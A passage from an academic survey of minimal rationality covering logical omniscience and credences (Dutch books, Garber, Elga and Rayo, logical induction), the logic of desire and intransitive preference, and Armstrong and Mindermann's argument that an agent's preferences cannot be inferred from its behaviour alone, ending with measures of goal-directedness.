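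- Perhaps agents needn't satisfy Harmonic Parts. In that case, the principle about action that it follows from has to go too, and with it the explanation of how beliefs guide choices. They do suspect that the half about conjunction could go on its own, because the argument for it assumes that people choose in the same way when they face two decisions together as when they face one.

The second reply fails for a reason that applies beyond this theory. The question-based account derives obvious consequences from constraints on which things are possible together, such as dates and months. But to represent Chip's ignorance about 107 and the customer's mistake at the till, we have to loosen those same constraints.

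### Oxygen for beliefs

Kipper and colleagues sketch what they call a tentative repair. Things generally show their dispositions only under normal conditions. A struck match, for example, lights only if there is oxygen around it. They propose that a belief consists of a content, which can still be a set of possible worlds, together with the circumstances in which the person would act on it. These circumstances include the question she faces, her state of mind, what is going on around her, and how someone presents the problem. Juliet might recall the last four digits if a friend asked for them but not when she has to dial, is panicking, or can hear loud music. Chip can act on the information about his code when he has to type it in but not when he needs a prime.

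Hoek had already objected to loosening the link in this way, arguing that if Mary eats beans every day because she thinks they will keep her healthy, her belief must influence her every day. An account on which it influences her only sometimes can't explain why she never misses a day. Kipper and colleagues answer that we accept fragility as an explanation of why a vase broke, even though fragile things break only in certain conditions.

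The comparison is fair, but we know much about what stops matches from lighting, and we can check for those causes without first seeing whether this match lights. Without similar knowledge about belief, we could blame any failure to draw a conclusion on abnormal circumstances. Someone who never drew any conclusions could then count as a believer whose circumstances were always abnormal. So the repair needs a theory of what keeps people from using information they have. Cherniak looked for one in the limits of memory. Those limits would explain both Juliet's hesitation in the booth and the woman's walk to the pharmacy, but probably not why so few people think of asking whether Kate is married.

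## Must an agent be certain of tautologies when belief comes in degrees?

People hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. A host who can't tell whether her guests will fit around three tables without quarrels might put the chance at a half. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and represent it by a number from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Bayesians hold that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability. On this standard theory, every tautology has a credence of 1, so a rational agent must be certain of it, even though credences allow for intermediate degrees of confidence in other claims. If no suitable seating plan exists, the theory requires the host to be certain of that before she tries any arrangement.

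### Where the 1 comes from

Take two sentences, "it will rain" and "the train will be late". Each could be true or false, so there are four combinations. A traveller divides her confidence among them, and the four numbers add up to 1 because exactly one combination will come about:

| | Train late | Train on time |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **No rain** | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Her credence in any sentence built from these two with "and", "or" and "not" is the sum of the cells where it is true. Her credence is 0.3 in rain, 0.5 in a late train, and 0.6 in at least one of the two. "It will rain or it won't" is true in all four cells, so her credence in it is 1, and it would still be 1 if she had divided her confidence differently. The same is true of Peirce's law, however hard it is to recognize as a tautology. "It will rain and it won't" is true in no cell, so her credence in it is 0.

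For the same reason, she can't be surer of a claim than she is of anything it entails. Every cell with rain and a late train is a cell with rain, so her credence in both together is at most her credence in rain. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it couldn't have been false, so "1 + 1 = 2" entails it. A perfect Bayesian would then have to be as sure of the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

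The traveller's table doesn't commit her to anything about π, though. A forum post, *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?*, describes a language for saying which regions of space and time are blue or contain an elephant. Anyone who assigns probabilities to all the combinations of such sentences has to be certain that a region contains an elephant or doesn't, but doesn't have to be certain of Fermat's Last Theorem. One reply points out that this is only because the language can't express the theorem, so the person doesn't assign it a probability. If the theorem is added to the language, her credence in it depends on whether she includes cases where it is false, and the laws of probability don't determine which cases to include.

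### Selling a euro for ninety cents

The best-known argument for obeying these laws is about betting. Suppose we measure an agent's credence in a sentence by the price at which she would be equally happy to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 euro if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in "it will rain or it won't" would sell the ticket for 90 cents. She must then pay out 1 euro whatever the weather, so she is certain to lose 10 cents.

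Someone who is surer of a conjunction than of one of its parts has a similar problem. Say her credence is 0.5 in "it will be sunny and windy" but only 0.4 in "it will be sunny". She buys a ticket on the first for 0.50 and sells one on the second for 0.40, which leaves her 0.10 down before the weather is known:

| Weather | She receives | She pays out | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny and windy | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
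| Sunny but not windy | 0 | 1.00 | −1.10 |
| Not sunny | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and an agent's credences are coherent if nobody could make a Dutch book against her. Bruno de Finetti proved that coherent credences obey the laws of probability.

Critics object that people rarely meet such a cunning bettor, or that nobody should let him choose his side of each bet. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, answers that these worries concern the argument's "dramatic device" and don't affect its underlying logic. This seems right, because the first agent values a guaranteed euro at 90 cents even if nobody ever offers her a bet.

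But that is a fault only if she could tell that the euro is certain. Suppose the host has a credence of 0.5 in "no seating plan works", which is in fact a tautology. She would sell a certain euro for 50 cents, but only a buyer who had already solved her problem could be sure of a profit. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't. A bookmaker who already knew the result of a horse race could also take her money, and nobody would call her irrational for losing it. The race might have gone differently and the seating problem couldn't, but the host can't use that difference to find out which side of the bet to take.

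In any case, the argument is about how people ought to bet. It starts with an agent who has a credence of 0.9 in a tautology, wants money and acts accordingly, so it can hardly show that such an agent is impossible.

### Possible as far as she knows

In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic standard, which ties coherence to what the agent knows. A case counts as possible for her unless she knows it can't arise. She must give a tautology a credence of 1 once she knows it is true, but until then she may be unsure. Someone who has filled in three of the four rows of the truth table for Peirce's law, and found it true in each, can reasonably give it a credence of 0.9.

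Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, objects that this approach keeps little of the mathematics that made probability theory useful, and that it relies on the disputed notion of knowledge. Another drawback, for an account of minimal rationality, is that an agent who knew no logic could satisfy Hacking's standard with any credences, including a credence of 1 in every sentence. To exclude such an agent, we would have to require every agent to know some logic, and Hacking's standard doesn't specify which.

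Garber agrees that the standard Bayesian account has to change. He finds it absurd that a Bayesian needn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds but must know the smallest prime number above a million. He also thinks that logical omniscience undermines the Bayesian account of ordinary scientific evidence. By 1915, astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way they couldn't explain. Einstein showed that year that his theory of gravity accounted for the shift, which made the theory more credible. But he was already certain of the shift, and on the usual Bayesian account, evidence with a credence of 1 can't change the credence of anything else.

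Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned that his theory entailed the shift, rather than learning of the shift itself. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known about the entailment as soon as he thought of the theory, so Garber has to let a reasoner be unsure whether a hypothesis *h* entails some evidence *e*. He does this by treating "*h* entails *e*" as an atomic sentence, like "it will rain", whose inner structure plays no role in assigning probabilities. He compares the result to a hand-held calculator for a particular problem, as opposed to a robot that does all of science in one perfect language.

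With three atomic sentences there are eight combinations. Garber excludes one of them, where *h* is true and entails *e* but *e* is false, since anyone who knows what "entails" means can apply modus ponens to it. If the scientist is already certain of *e*, only four combinations are left with a credence above zero. Here are the numbers from Garber's own example:

| | *h* entails *e* | *h* doesn't entail *e* |
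|---|---|---|
| ***h* is true** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| ***h* is false** | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The scientist starts with a credence of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 in *h*. When he discovers that *h* entails *e*, he discards the right-hand column, and his credence in *h* rises to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Such a discovery raises the scientist's credence in a theory only if he thought the entailment more likely if the theory was true than if it was false.

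This is a compromise, because Garber's scientist must still be certain of every tautology he can build from his atomic sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Oddly, the scientist must be certain that a long tautology of this kind is *true*, yet he may be unsure whether it is a tautology. Garber sees no contradiction in this, but for anyone it bothers, he offers an extra rule that makes the scientist certain of both.

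Even this much logic is feasible only for small problems. With three atomic sentences, the truth table has eight rows. But the formal version of Garber's theory allows infinitely many atomic sentences, and the seating problem has 120. To be certain of every tautology in that problem, the host would again have to know whether her dinner was possible. Checking whether a long sentence is a tautology is the same task as checking whether its negation is consistent, so Cherniak's complexity argument applies directly.

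Garber can avoid this by choosing a smaller language. If "there is a seating plan" is treated as one atomic sentence, the host can have a credence of 0.5 in it, although it is a huge combination of claims about who sits where. This is sensible advice for someone setting up a calculation, but it is incomplete as a condition on agents, because the logic the host must know now depends on where a theorist stops analysing her sentences. We still need something about the host herself that determines how much of their logical structure she must recognise.

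### Watson and the note

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) begin with a case that standard decision theory gets wrong. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. It is obviously reasonable for him to look at it. But if Watson's credences obey the laws of probability, he is already certain of the answer, so the theory counts picking up the note as a waste of effort.

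Dropping the laws altogether would let Watson look, but it would also let him be surer that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo would like to require agents to respect the *obvious* entailments, but they show that chains of easy steps cause the same trouble for a single set of credences as for belief. Write q(A) for an agent's credence in A. If each sentence in a proof obviously entails the next, and the agent respects every step, then

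q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

so she is at least as sure of the last line as of the first, however long the proof. We could let her lose a little confidence at each step. If she may be 0.01 less sure of each line than of the one before, her credence can fall from 1 to 0 in a hundred steps. But then she may also be 0.01 surer that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

Elga and Rayo's solution is a version of the fragmentation theory of belief, with credences. Suppose two people both know how to spell "dreamt", and each needs an English word ending in "mt" for a crossword. One fills it in and the other can't think of it. The second would use the word correctly in an essay, and would say yes if someone asked whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt". She has the information for those purposes but not for the crossword. They therefore describe an agent by a table that lists the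 conditions in which she might have to choose, with a set of credences for each. The credences in each row obey the laws of probability, and she should do whatever has the best expected result according to the row for her present condition.

When an agent is attending to "it is sunny" and "it is windy", the table's row for that condition must include the information that "it is sunny and windy" is true just when both sentences are. It needn't include the corresponding information about sentences she isn't attending to. So she can grasp each obvious logical step in some condition without ever having all the steps available at once.

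Moriarty, in another example, offers Watson a bet. For £5, Watson will win £100 if the following is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

This is a contradiction. The first part is true just when S is, and the last part just when W is, but the middle part denies that both are true. Watson doesn't see this at first, because he is attending to the whole sentence and not to its parts. If he gives it even a 20 per cent chance, the bet looks worth £15 to him. But he can also choose to think, attending to "S" and "not W", then to "(S and not W) or S", and so on. Each step makes new logical information available to him, and he keeps it in every row of his table. At the end the sentence has a credence of 0 in every row, and he declines the bet.

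Elga and Rayo treat each shift of attention as a choice that Watson can make well or badly, depending on the effort it takes and what he expects to gain. Cherniak required every believer to be able to pick inferences worth making, and Elga and Rayo bring that ability into decision theory. They also face the regress Cherniak described, because deciding whether to think takes thought. They accept that at some point an agent just has to pick something.

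Elga and Rayo use sets of possible worlds, so to allow for Watson's mistake they have to include worlds where words such as "and" don't obey their usual truth tables. His ignorance in any one row of the table is then ignorance about what a sentence means. A critic could object that people also make mistakes about mathematics itself. Elga and Rayo reply that an agent's beliefs depend on the whole table, so someone can believe an impossibility even if no single row assigns it a high credence.

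On this account, an agent needn't be certain of every tautology she has in mind. The negation of Moriarty's sentence is a tautology, and Watson is unsure of it even though he has the sentence firmly in mind. But if he could attend to the sentence and all its parts at once, he would have to be certain of the negation, and even this requirement may be too demanding. In an example that Elga and Rayo credit to Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player is waiting for a card from a shuffled pack. Her credence is 4/52 that it will be an ace, 13/52 that it will be a heart, and 1/52 that it will be the ace of hearts. While she attends to "it's an ace" and "it's a heart", the theory requires her to have a credence of exactly 16/52 that it will be an ace or a heart. Many reasonable card players couldn't work out that number. Elga and Rayo concede the point and call their model a toy. They expect a realistic account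 of what is obvious to people to be "too messy and idiosyncratic to admit of a concise mathematical characterization".

### A market in sentences

Another approach is to ask how an agent's credences should change as it thinks, rather than what it must be certain of today. Garrabrant and colleagues do this with an imaginary stock market. Each sentence in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, is a share worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's credence in a sentence on day *n* is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly publishes theorems. By day *n*, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

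The traders are computer programs that read the prices and place orders. Each trader's running time on day *n* can grow no faster than in proportion to some fixed power of *n*. A trader's shares have a value under each assignment of true and false to the sentences that obeys the truth tables and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if, under these assignments, there is a limit to how much it could ever have lost but no limit to how much it could have gained. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits its prices. This weakens the betting argument, since the reasoner has to be safe only from bettors whose own computing power is limited.

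Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader could have lost at most $4.50 before then. From day 10 it gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. A trader who can buy "P or not P" at 90 cents makes 10 cents at once, without waiting for a proof, because every valuation obeys the truth tables.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets this standard, and they prove a number of things about any reasoner that does:

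- The price of every sentence eventually settles down. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever.
- The price of every provable sentence approaches 1, the price of every refutable one approaches 0, and the final prices obey the laws of probability.
- If a fast method generates an endless list of theorems, one for each day, the price of the theorem for day *n* on day *n* itself approaches 1, even if its proof won't appear until long afterwards. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.
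- If nobody can predict the late digits of π efficiently, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

These results don't determine the price of a given tautology on a given day. Suppose "P or not P" costs 90 cents for a thousand days and 1 dollar after that. A trader that bought one share a day has made 100 dollars and will make no more, so it hasn't exploited the market. We can change a logical inductor's prices however we like on finitely many days, and it will still be a logical inductor. On any day, the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero, so infinitely many tautologies have a price of zero. They say that the algorithm converges slowly and is impractical.

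So a reasoner can be unsure of tautologies at every stage and still have credences that improve in an orderly way. Some recent work assumes such uncertainty. *Math for AI safety* (2026) proposes logical induction for programs that have to estimate whether another program will cooperate before either has found a proof. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor that gives probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 to statements it could in principle deduce, because its computing time is limited. Computable methods also have limits. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm doesn't always become certain of a true general statement as it checks more of the statement's instances, and an earlier theorem by Sawin and Demski implies that it couldn't do so without losing some of its other merits. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) gives further results about the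 limits of computable inductive logics.

A logical inductor is not yet an agent, because it has no goals and doesn't decide what to think about. Its way of learning is also unlike most human reasoning. As *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out, it gives more weight to methods of prediction that have done well in the past, and in that sense it reasons inductively even about logic. Watson analyzed Moriarty's sentence, whereas a logical inductor might come to distrust it because many sentences of that kind had turned out false.

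Suppose we give it goals anyway, and have it use its prices as probabilities when it chooses. On some early day it prices "it will rain" at 0.3 and "it won't rain" at 0.6, which add up to 0.9 even though one of them is certain to be true. Getting wet is as bad as losing 10 euros, and carrying an umbrella is as bad as losing 2. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 without the umbrella and 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.8 with it, so the agent takes it. A coherent agent with credences of 1/3 and 2/3 would compare 3.33 with 2 and do the same. The missing 0.1 reduces both expected losses by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice. It does matter when the agent compares a gamble with something it treats as certain, for instance when someone offers 95 cents in cash for a ticket on "it will rain or it won't".

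The definition of a logical inductor also allows every sentence to have a price of 1 for the first million days. Rain and no rain would then count equally in every decision, as would all other alternatives, so the agent would take its umbrella as readily in a drought as in a storm. Its credence in "it will rain or it won't" would be 1, but its observations would make no difference to what it does. The agent with the missing 0.1 is less certain of the tautology but much easier to recognize as having beliefs about the weather, because its credences in rain and in no rain can still change with the evidence.

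## What must be assumed about rationality to say what an agent wants?

A woman who takes an umbrella on a dull morning probably expects rain, but her neighbours can conclude this only by assuming that she wants to stay dry. If she loved getting wet and hated strong sunlight, the same umbrella would suggest that she expected a hot day. Similarly, they can work out what she wants only by assuming something about what she believes and how well she acts on it. Logic would help them if it ruled out many combinations of desires.

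### What nobody could want

Vanderveken models desire in almost the same way as belief. Write Desire(a) for the set of possible denotation assignments on which all of agent a's desires come true. He requires this set to contain at least one assignment. Then:

a desires P if and only if a has in mind every concept and attribute in P, P is true on every assignment in Desire(a), and P is false in at least one circumstance according to a.

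Vanderveken adds the last condition, which belief lacks, because he thinks every desire involves a preference, so the agent must see some way for things to be otherwise. Someone can want to drink sake, or want not to drink it, but nobody can want it to be true that they either drink it or don't. The agent may think she already has what she wants, since Vanderveken counts pleasure as a desire whose object the agent believes to exist.

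Nobody can desire a pure contradiction either, because it is false on every assignment and Desire(a) is never empty. But people can desire things they believe to be impossible, such as for someone they love to live forever.

Intention is more demanding. On Vanderveken's account, people can intend only their own present or future actions, and they can't intend what they believe to be impossible or inevitable. They also needn't intend every effect they foresee. A man may turn down an offer knowing that this will irritate the woman who made it, without wanting or intending to irritate her.

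The ban on contradictory desires has the same weakness as the ban on contradictory beliefs. Suppose again that no seating plan will keep the host's quarrelling guests apart. The proposition that everyone has a seat and no quarrelling pair shares a table is then a contradiction, so the ban implies that she can't want or intend it. But she spends the whole evening trying to achieve it. The ban is plausible only for contradictions that a person could hardly fail to notice, such as locking a door and leaving it unlocked at the same moment.

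Vanderveken also makes two separate claims about ability. The first is that nobody intends to do what she believes she can't do, and the second is that whoever intends to do something believes she can do it. A driver whose car is stuck in snow may push it with no idea whether it will move. She is trying to free the car, so the second claim looks false, but she hasn't violated the first. If she were certain that the car wouldn't move, she might still push it to convince her passenger of that, but then she would intend only to convince him.

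### Wanting to stay and wanting to leave

In Vanderveken's logic, whoever desires two things desires them both together, which makes ordinary ambivalence hard to describe. Suppose a nurse in Leeds is offered a job in Lisbon. She wants to go because the pay is good, and she wants to stay because her parents are old. In this logic, she would desire to both leave and not leave, which is a contradiction.

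His answer is that the reasons are part of what she desires. Her full desires are to leave for the sake of the pay and to stay for the sake of her parents. This doesn't solve the problem, because she still can't both leave and stay. He could say instead that she wants the pay and wants to be near her parents, and that neither desire is about leaving or staying. Both could come true if somebody in Leeds raised her wages. But then she doesn't want to leave, which is hard to accept if she has been reading about flats in Lisbon all week.

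In *Norms for pure desire*, Verdejo (2020) treats consistency among desires as a norm that people can break. His example is Theresa, who sincerely wants Britain to leave the European Union and also wants it to remain, and can give good reasons for each. He proposes that a person ought not to desire both P and not-P at the same time. This norm doesn't settle which desire Theresa should give up, and she may be rational on the whole even if she gives up neither.

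Many philosophers deny that there are any such norms, and Verdejo discusses several of their examples. Michael Bratman points out that he can want to play basketball today and want to finish a chapter today, knowing that he can't do both. It would be a mistake to *plan* to do both, but the two desires are fine. Verdejo replies that these desires are consistent in themselves, because nothing in the idea of playing basketball rules out finishing a chapter. They conflict only with what Bratman knows about his day.

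That reply isn't available in Neil Sinhababu's example of someone who wants to marry George Clooney and also wants to stay single. If Clooney asked her, "Do you want to marry me?", Verdejo thinks "yes, and also no" would be an unreasonable answer. In his view, a person with equally strong reasons on both sides should say that she doesn't know what she wants. He says the same about Patricia Marino's case of someone who wants a friend to win a prize because she is a friend, and wants her to lose because he is competing for it too.

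Clooney would certainly find "yes, and also no" frustrating, because a man who asks this question usually needs to know what the other person is going to do, and the answer doesn't tell him. His frustration therefore supports Bratman's view that plans have to be consistent. But if a close friend asked the same question over a drink, the answer would make perfect sense.

People can have conflicting desires more easily than conflicting beliefs, and Bernard Williams noticed a difference that explains why. When someone discovers that two of her beliefs can't both be true, at least one of them tends to weaken. Discovering that two of her desires can't both be satisfied has no such effect, and the one she decides against may persist as regret. If the nurse goes to Lisbon and misses her parents, that doesn't show she never wanted to go.

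Verdejo gives a better reason for thinking that desires must respect *some* logic. If a man said that he wanted the wall to be green but had no wish for it to have a colour, we would doubt that he understood what he was saying. This argument requires an agent to have some grasp of what her desires involve, and the nurse does. She knows that she can't both go and stay, which is why the decision is hard.

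So someone can be ambivalent and still have desires, as long as the ambivalence is limited. Someone who wanted everything and its opposite, all equally strongly, would be like the fully credulous reasoner, and nobody could use her desires to explain what she did.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Davidson thought that having preferences at all involves having transitive ones, meaning that whoever prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*. He doubted that anyone's preferences could go round in a circle.

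A possible counterexample is a woman who compares three flats using a rule. If two rents differ by 100 euros or less, she takes the bigger flat, and otherwise she takes the cheaper one.

| Flat | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 euros | 60 m² |
| B | 800 euros | 50 m² |
| C | 700 euros | 40 m² |

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the bigger flat costs only 100 euros more. But A costs 200 euros more than C, so she prefers C to A. Once we know her rule, we can predict which of any two flats she will take. We can also be sure that she would rather have any of the three than sleep at the station. But we can't predict from these preferences which flat she will take when all three are available, because she prefers another flat to each of them. Like a contradictory belief, her circular preferences leave her without guidance on one matter and don't affect the rest.

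Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2023), in *Abstract rationality*, offer a way to say more exactly what has gone wrong. They consider all of a person's attitudes together, including beliefs, desires, preferences and intentions. A theory of rationality, in their sense, classifies some sets of attitudes as rational and the others as irrational. Given such a theory, a person's attitudes are

- *consistent* if they are rational already or could become so by adding attitudes
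- *complete* if they are rational already or could become so by removing attitudes
- *closed* if they include every attitude that belongs to all the rational sets containing them.

Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, but has never compared tea with cocoa. If rationality requires transitivity, his attitudes aren't closed, because he lacks a preference for tea over cocoa. They are still consistent, because he could add it. The woman with the flats has inconsistent attitudes, because she can't fix them by adding preferences and has to give one up.

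Dietrich and colleagues therefore classify transitivity as a closedness condition and the rule against circular preferences as a consistency condition. Transitivity by itself doesn't forbid circles. An agent that preferred everything to everything, including each thing to itself, would be transitive because it would have every preference that its other preferences required. Davidson found circular preferences unimaginable, so the constraint he needed was consistency. The man who hasn't compared tea with cocoa violates transitivity but still has preferences.

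These definitions don't specify which requirements an agent must meet, which the theory of rationality has to supply. They also concern only how a person's attitudes fit together. An agent with no attitudes is consistent under any theory that counts at least one set of attitudes as rational. And the definitions don't require someone with consistent desires to act on them.

### A machine that always goes left

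A machine at a fork can go left or right, and it always goes left. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that we can't work out what the machine wants from its behaviour alone, however long we watch.

Some programs learn what people want by observing them, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Such a program infers a *reward function*, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. Most of these programs assume that people do what they want, apart from random slips. Suppose a smoker who wants to give up still accepts nine out of ten cigarettes. A program that treats her refusals as random slips will conclude that she prefers smoking. More data won't correct the mistake, because she will keep accepting most of the cigarettes she is offered.

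To allow for people who are irrational in regular ways, Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into two parts. One part is a reward function R. The other is a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and turns it into a *policy*, a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. All the agent's skill, bias and forgetfulness go into the planner. If π is the policy we observe, any pair that satisfies

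p(R) = π

explains everything the agent does. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner fits. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward. So the machine at the fork might have any reward function at all.

Three of the possible pairs are especially simple:

| Reading of the machine | Reward for left | Reward for right | What the planner does |
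|---|---|---|---|
| It gets what it wants | 1 | 0 | picks the highest reward |
| It always acts against its wants | −1 | 0 | picks the lowest reward |
| It has no preference | 0 | 0 | goes left, whatever the rewards |

Logical consistency doesn't rule out any of these readings. The machine can consistently want to go left, as on the first reading, or prefer to go right, as on the second. On the third, it has no preferences that could conflict. The readings differ in how the machine's wants are connected to its movements, and a consistency condition on attitudes doesn't cover that connection.

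Not knowing what a machine wants matters to anyone who wants to help it. Suppose we must choose left or right for it and know nothing about its rewards. If we pick left, the rewards might be −1 for left and 1 for right, and the machine would lose 2 points compared with going right, the largest possible loss. If we toss a coin, it would lose 1 point on average in that case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function on which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose.

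### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether the simplest reading would be the right one. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Their argument has three steps.

1. Any pair that fits the agent's behaviour can be turned into the policy by a very short program, which just applies the planner to the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
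2. Each of the three readings can be written out from the policy by another short program. For the first, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that picks the highest reward. So these readings are hardly more complex than the policy.
3. It follows that they are among the simplest pairs that fit, for any agent, including a human being.

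We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible account of a person from one that reverses her desires. Suppose R is a good description of what she wants and p of how she reasons. We can put a minus sign in front of every reward in R and change p so that it reverses the signs again before using them. The new pair predicts exactly the same behaviour and is only slightly longer, but according to it she wants the opposite of everything she seems to want.

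A sensible account of a human being is probably much more complicated than any of the three simple readings. It would have to explain, for example, how far an irrelevant number can raise the price someone will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also depend on judgements about what counts as a mistake, which vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about complexity as a conjecture with informal evidence, and the point about mirror images doesn't depend on it. The conjecture also assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the correct account of a person was a single character.

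But people constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

### Which readings does minimal rationality exclude?

Cherniak's condition on action, that an agent must attempt some of the actions that suit its beliefs and desires, is an assumption of this kind, and it rules out some readings. A machine that wants to go right, knows which way right is and always goes left doesn't meet the condition, so Cherniak can say that the second reading in the table doesn't describe an agent with that desire. The mirror image of an ordinary person fails in the same way, because she would spend her life avoiding what she wanted.

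Looking inside a machine for the place where it stores its rewards may not settle what it wants. Suppose we find a table of numbers and a mechanism that picks the action with the lowest one. We could say that the numbers are rewards and the machine seeks low ones, or that they are penalties and it minimizes them. The mechanism is the same under both descriptions. If a desire is by definition something that tends to bring about its own satisfaction, only the second description is correct.

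The third reading is different because it may be true. A machine whose steering wheel is jammed to the left, for example, always goes left without wanting anything. Cherniak's condition doesn't rule this reading out, since it applies only to things that have beliefs and desires.

It doesn't rule out the first reading either. If we say that an agent wants to do exactly what it does at every moment, then all its actions satisfy its desires, and it is as rational as anyone could ask. The smoker wants each cigarette she accepts and wants to refuse each one she refuses. The woman who walked to the pharmacy on a Sunday afternoon wanted to stand outside a locked door. To exclude such readings we need assumptions about desires as well as about reasoning. People make several:

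- Desires are mostly about results, which an agent could reach in more than one way, and not about particular movements.
- They last for some time and influence what the agent does in many different situations.
- People want roughly the same kinds of thing as one another, such as food, company and the medicine they went out to buy.
- Mistakes have causes, such as haste, a poor memory or a false belief, and people regret them.

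None of these assumptions follows from the requirement that a person's attitudes be consistent. They are also less safe to make about machines than about people. The assumption about company and medicine plainly doesn't apply to machines, and we may not know what mistakes a machine typically makes.

Another reason to reject the reading on which the smoker wants whatever she does is that we can't write down that reward function until we know what she will do, so it never helps us predict anything. The pedestrian who steps onto the crossing has to judge what the driver wants before she sees whether he brakes. To do that, she needs to attribute to him a few lasting desires that apply to situations she hasn't seen him in. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, which makes the problem clearer but leaves out prediction, the main purpose for which people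 attribute desires.

### Two ways to measure goal-directedness

We could test the assumption that desires are about results by asking how well a goal predicts what an agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies this. It starts with a *utility function*, which scores how good each outcome would be if the agent had a certain goal. To allow for agents that pursue the goal badly, the test compares the agent with imaginary ones ranging from the most competent to the least.

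Suppose a cart starts in the middle of a corridor. A parcel lies at the left or the right end, with equal chances, and the cart can see which. We want to know whether its goal is to reach the parcel, so we set the utility at 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The measurement then goes like this:

1. Choose a level of success *u*, such as reaching the parcel 70 per cent of the time.
2. Among all the policies that succeed at exactly that level, find the most random one, which assumes nothing else about the cart. Here it goes towards the parcel with probability *u*, wherever the parcel is.
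3. Do the same for every level of success that a cart could attain.
4. Find which of these policies best predicts what the real cart does, and record how much better it does than a blind guess.

For a single decision with two options, the score is

the largest value, over all *u*, of the average of log₂(probability given to the cart's actual move) + 1.

Blind guessing gives every move a probability of ½, and log₂(½) is −1, so adding 1 gives blind guessing a score of zero. The highest possible score is 1. In longer problems the most random policy is harder to find, but if the cart can always observe its situation, one can calculate the policy by working backwards from the last decision.

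Here are the scores of four carts, for the goal of reaching the parcel and for the goal of ending up on the left:

| What the cart does | Goal: reach the parcel | Goal: end up on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the parcel | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the parcel nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the parcel | 1 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 |

The cart in the second row isn't perfect, but the goal still predicts its movements much better than guessing would, which is why the test includes carts of every competence. The last row shows what we gain by letting the parcel move. A cart that always goes left reaches the parcel half the time, but the goal of reaching the parcel doesn't help predict the cart's movements.

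The problem of signs returns in the third row. The test allows every attainable level of success, including zero, so a cart that avoids the parcel scores as highly as one that seeks it. To tell them apart, we have to add the assumption that an agent tends to *achieve* its goals, which is Cherniak's condition again. We also had to choose which goals to test. The jammed machine gets the maximum score for wanting to be on the left, and if we allowed every conceivable utility function, any machine that acted predictably would get the maximum score for at least one of them.

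*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) approaches the second difficulty by comparing two ways of producing a policy at random. The first picks from all policies with equal probability. The second is more goal-directed. For instance, it might pick a reward function at random and take the policy that earns the most reward under it. The goal-directedness of a policy is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first.

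At the fork, this measure gives the machine no credit for always going left. Half of all the policies that never vary go left, and so do half of the policies that are best for a random reward, so the ratio is 1. To get a different result we need a slightly richer world. Suppose a robot can be in the kitchen or the hall, and at each step it can stay or change rooms. There are four policies. If the reward depends only on which room the robot is in, the best policy is always to go to the better room and stay there:

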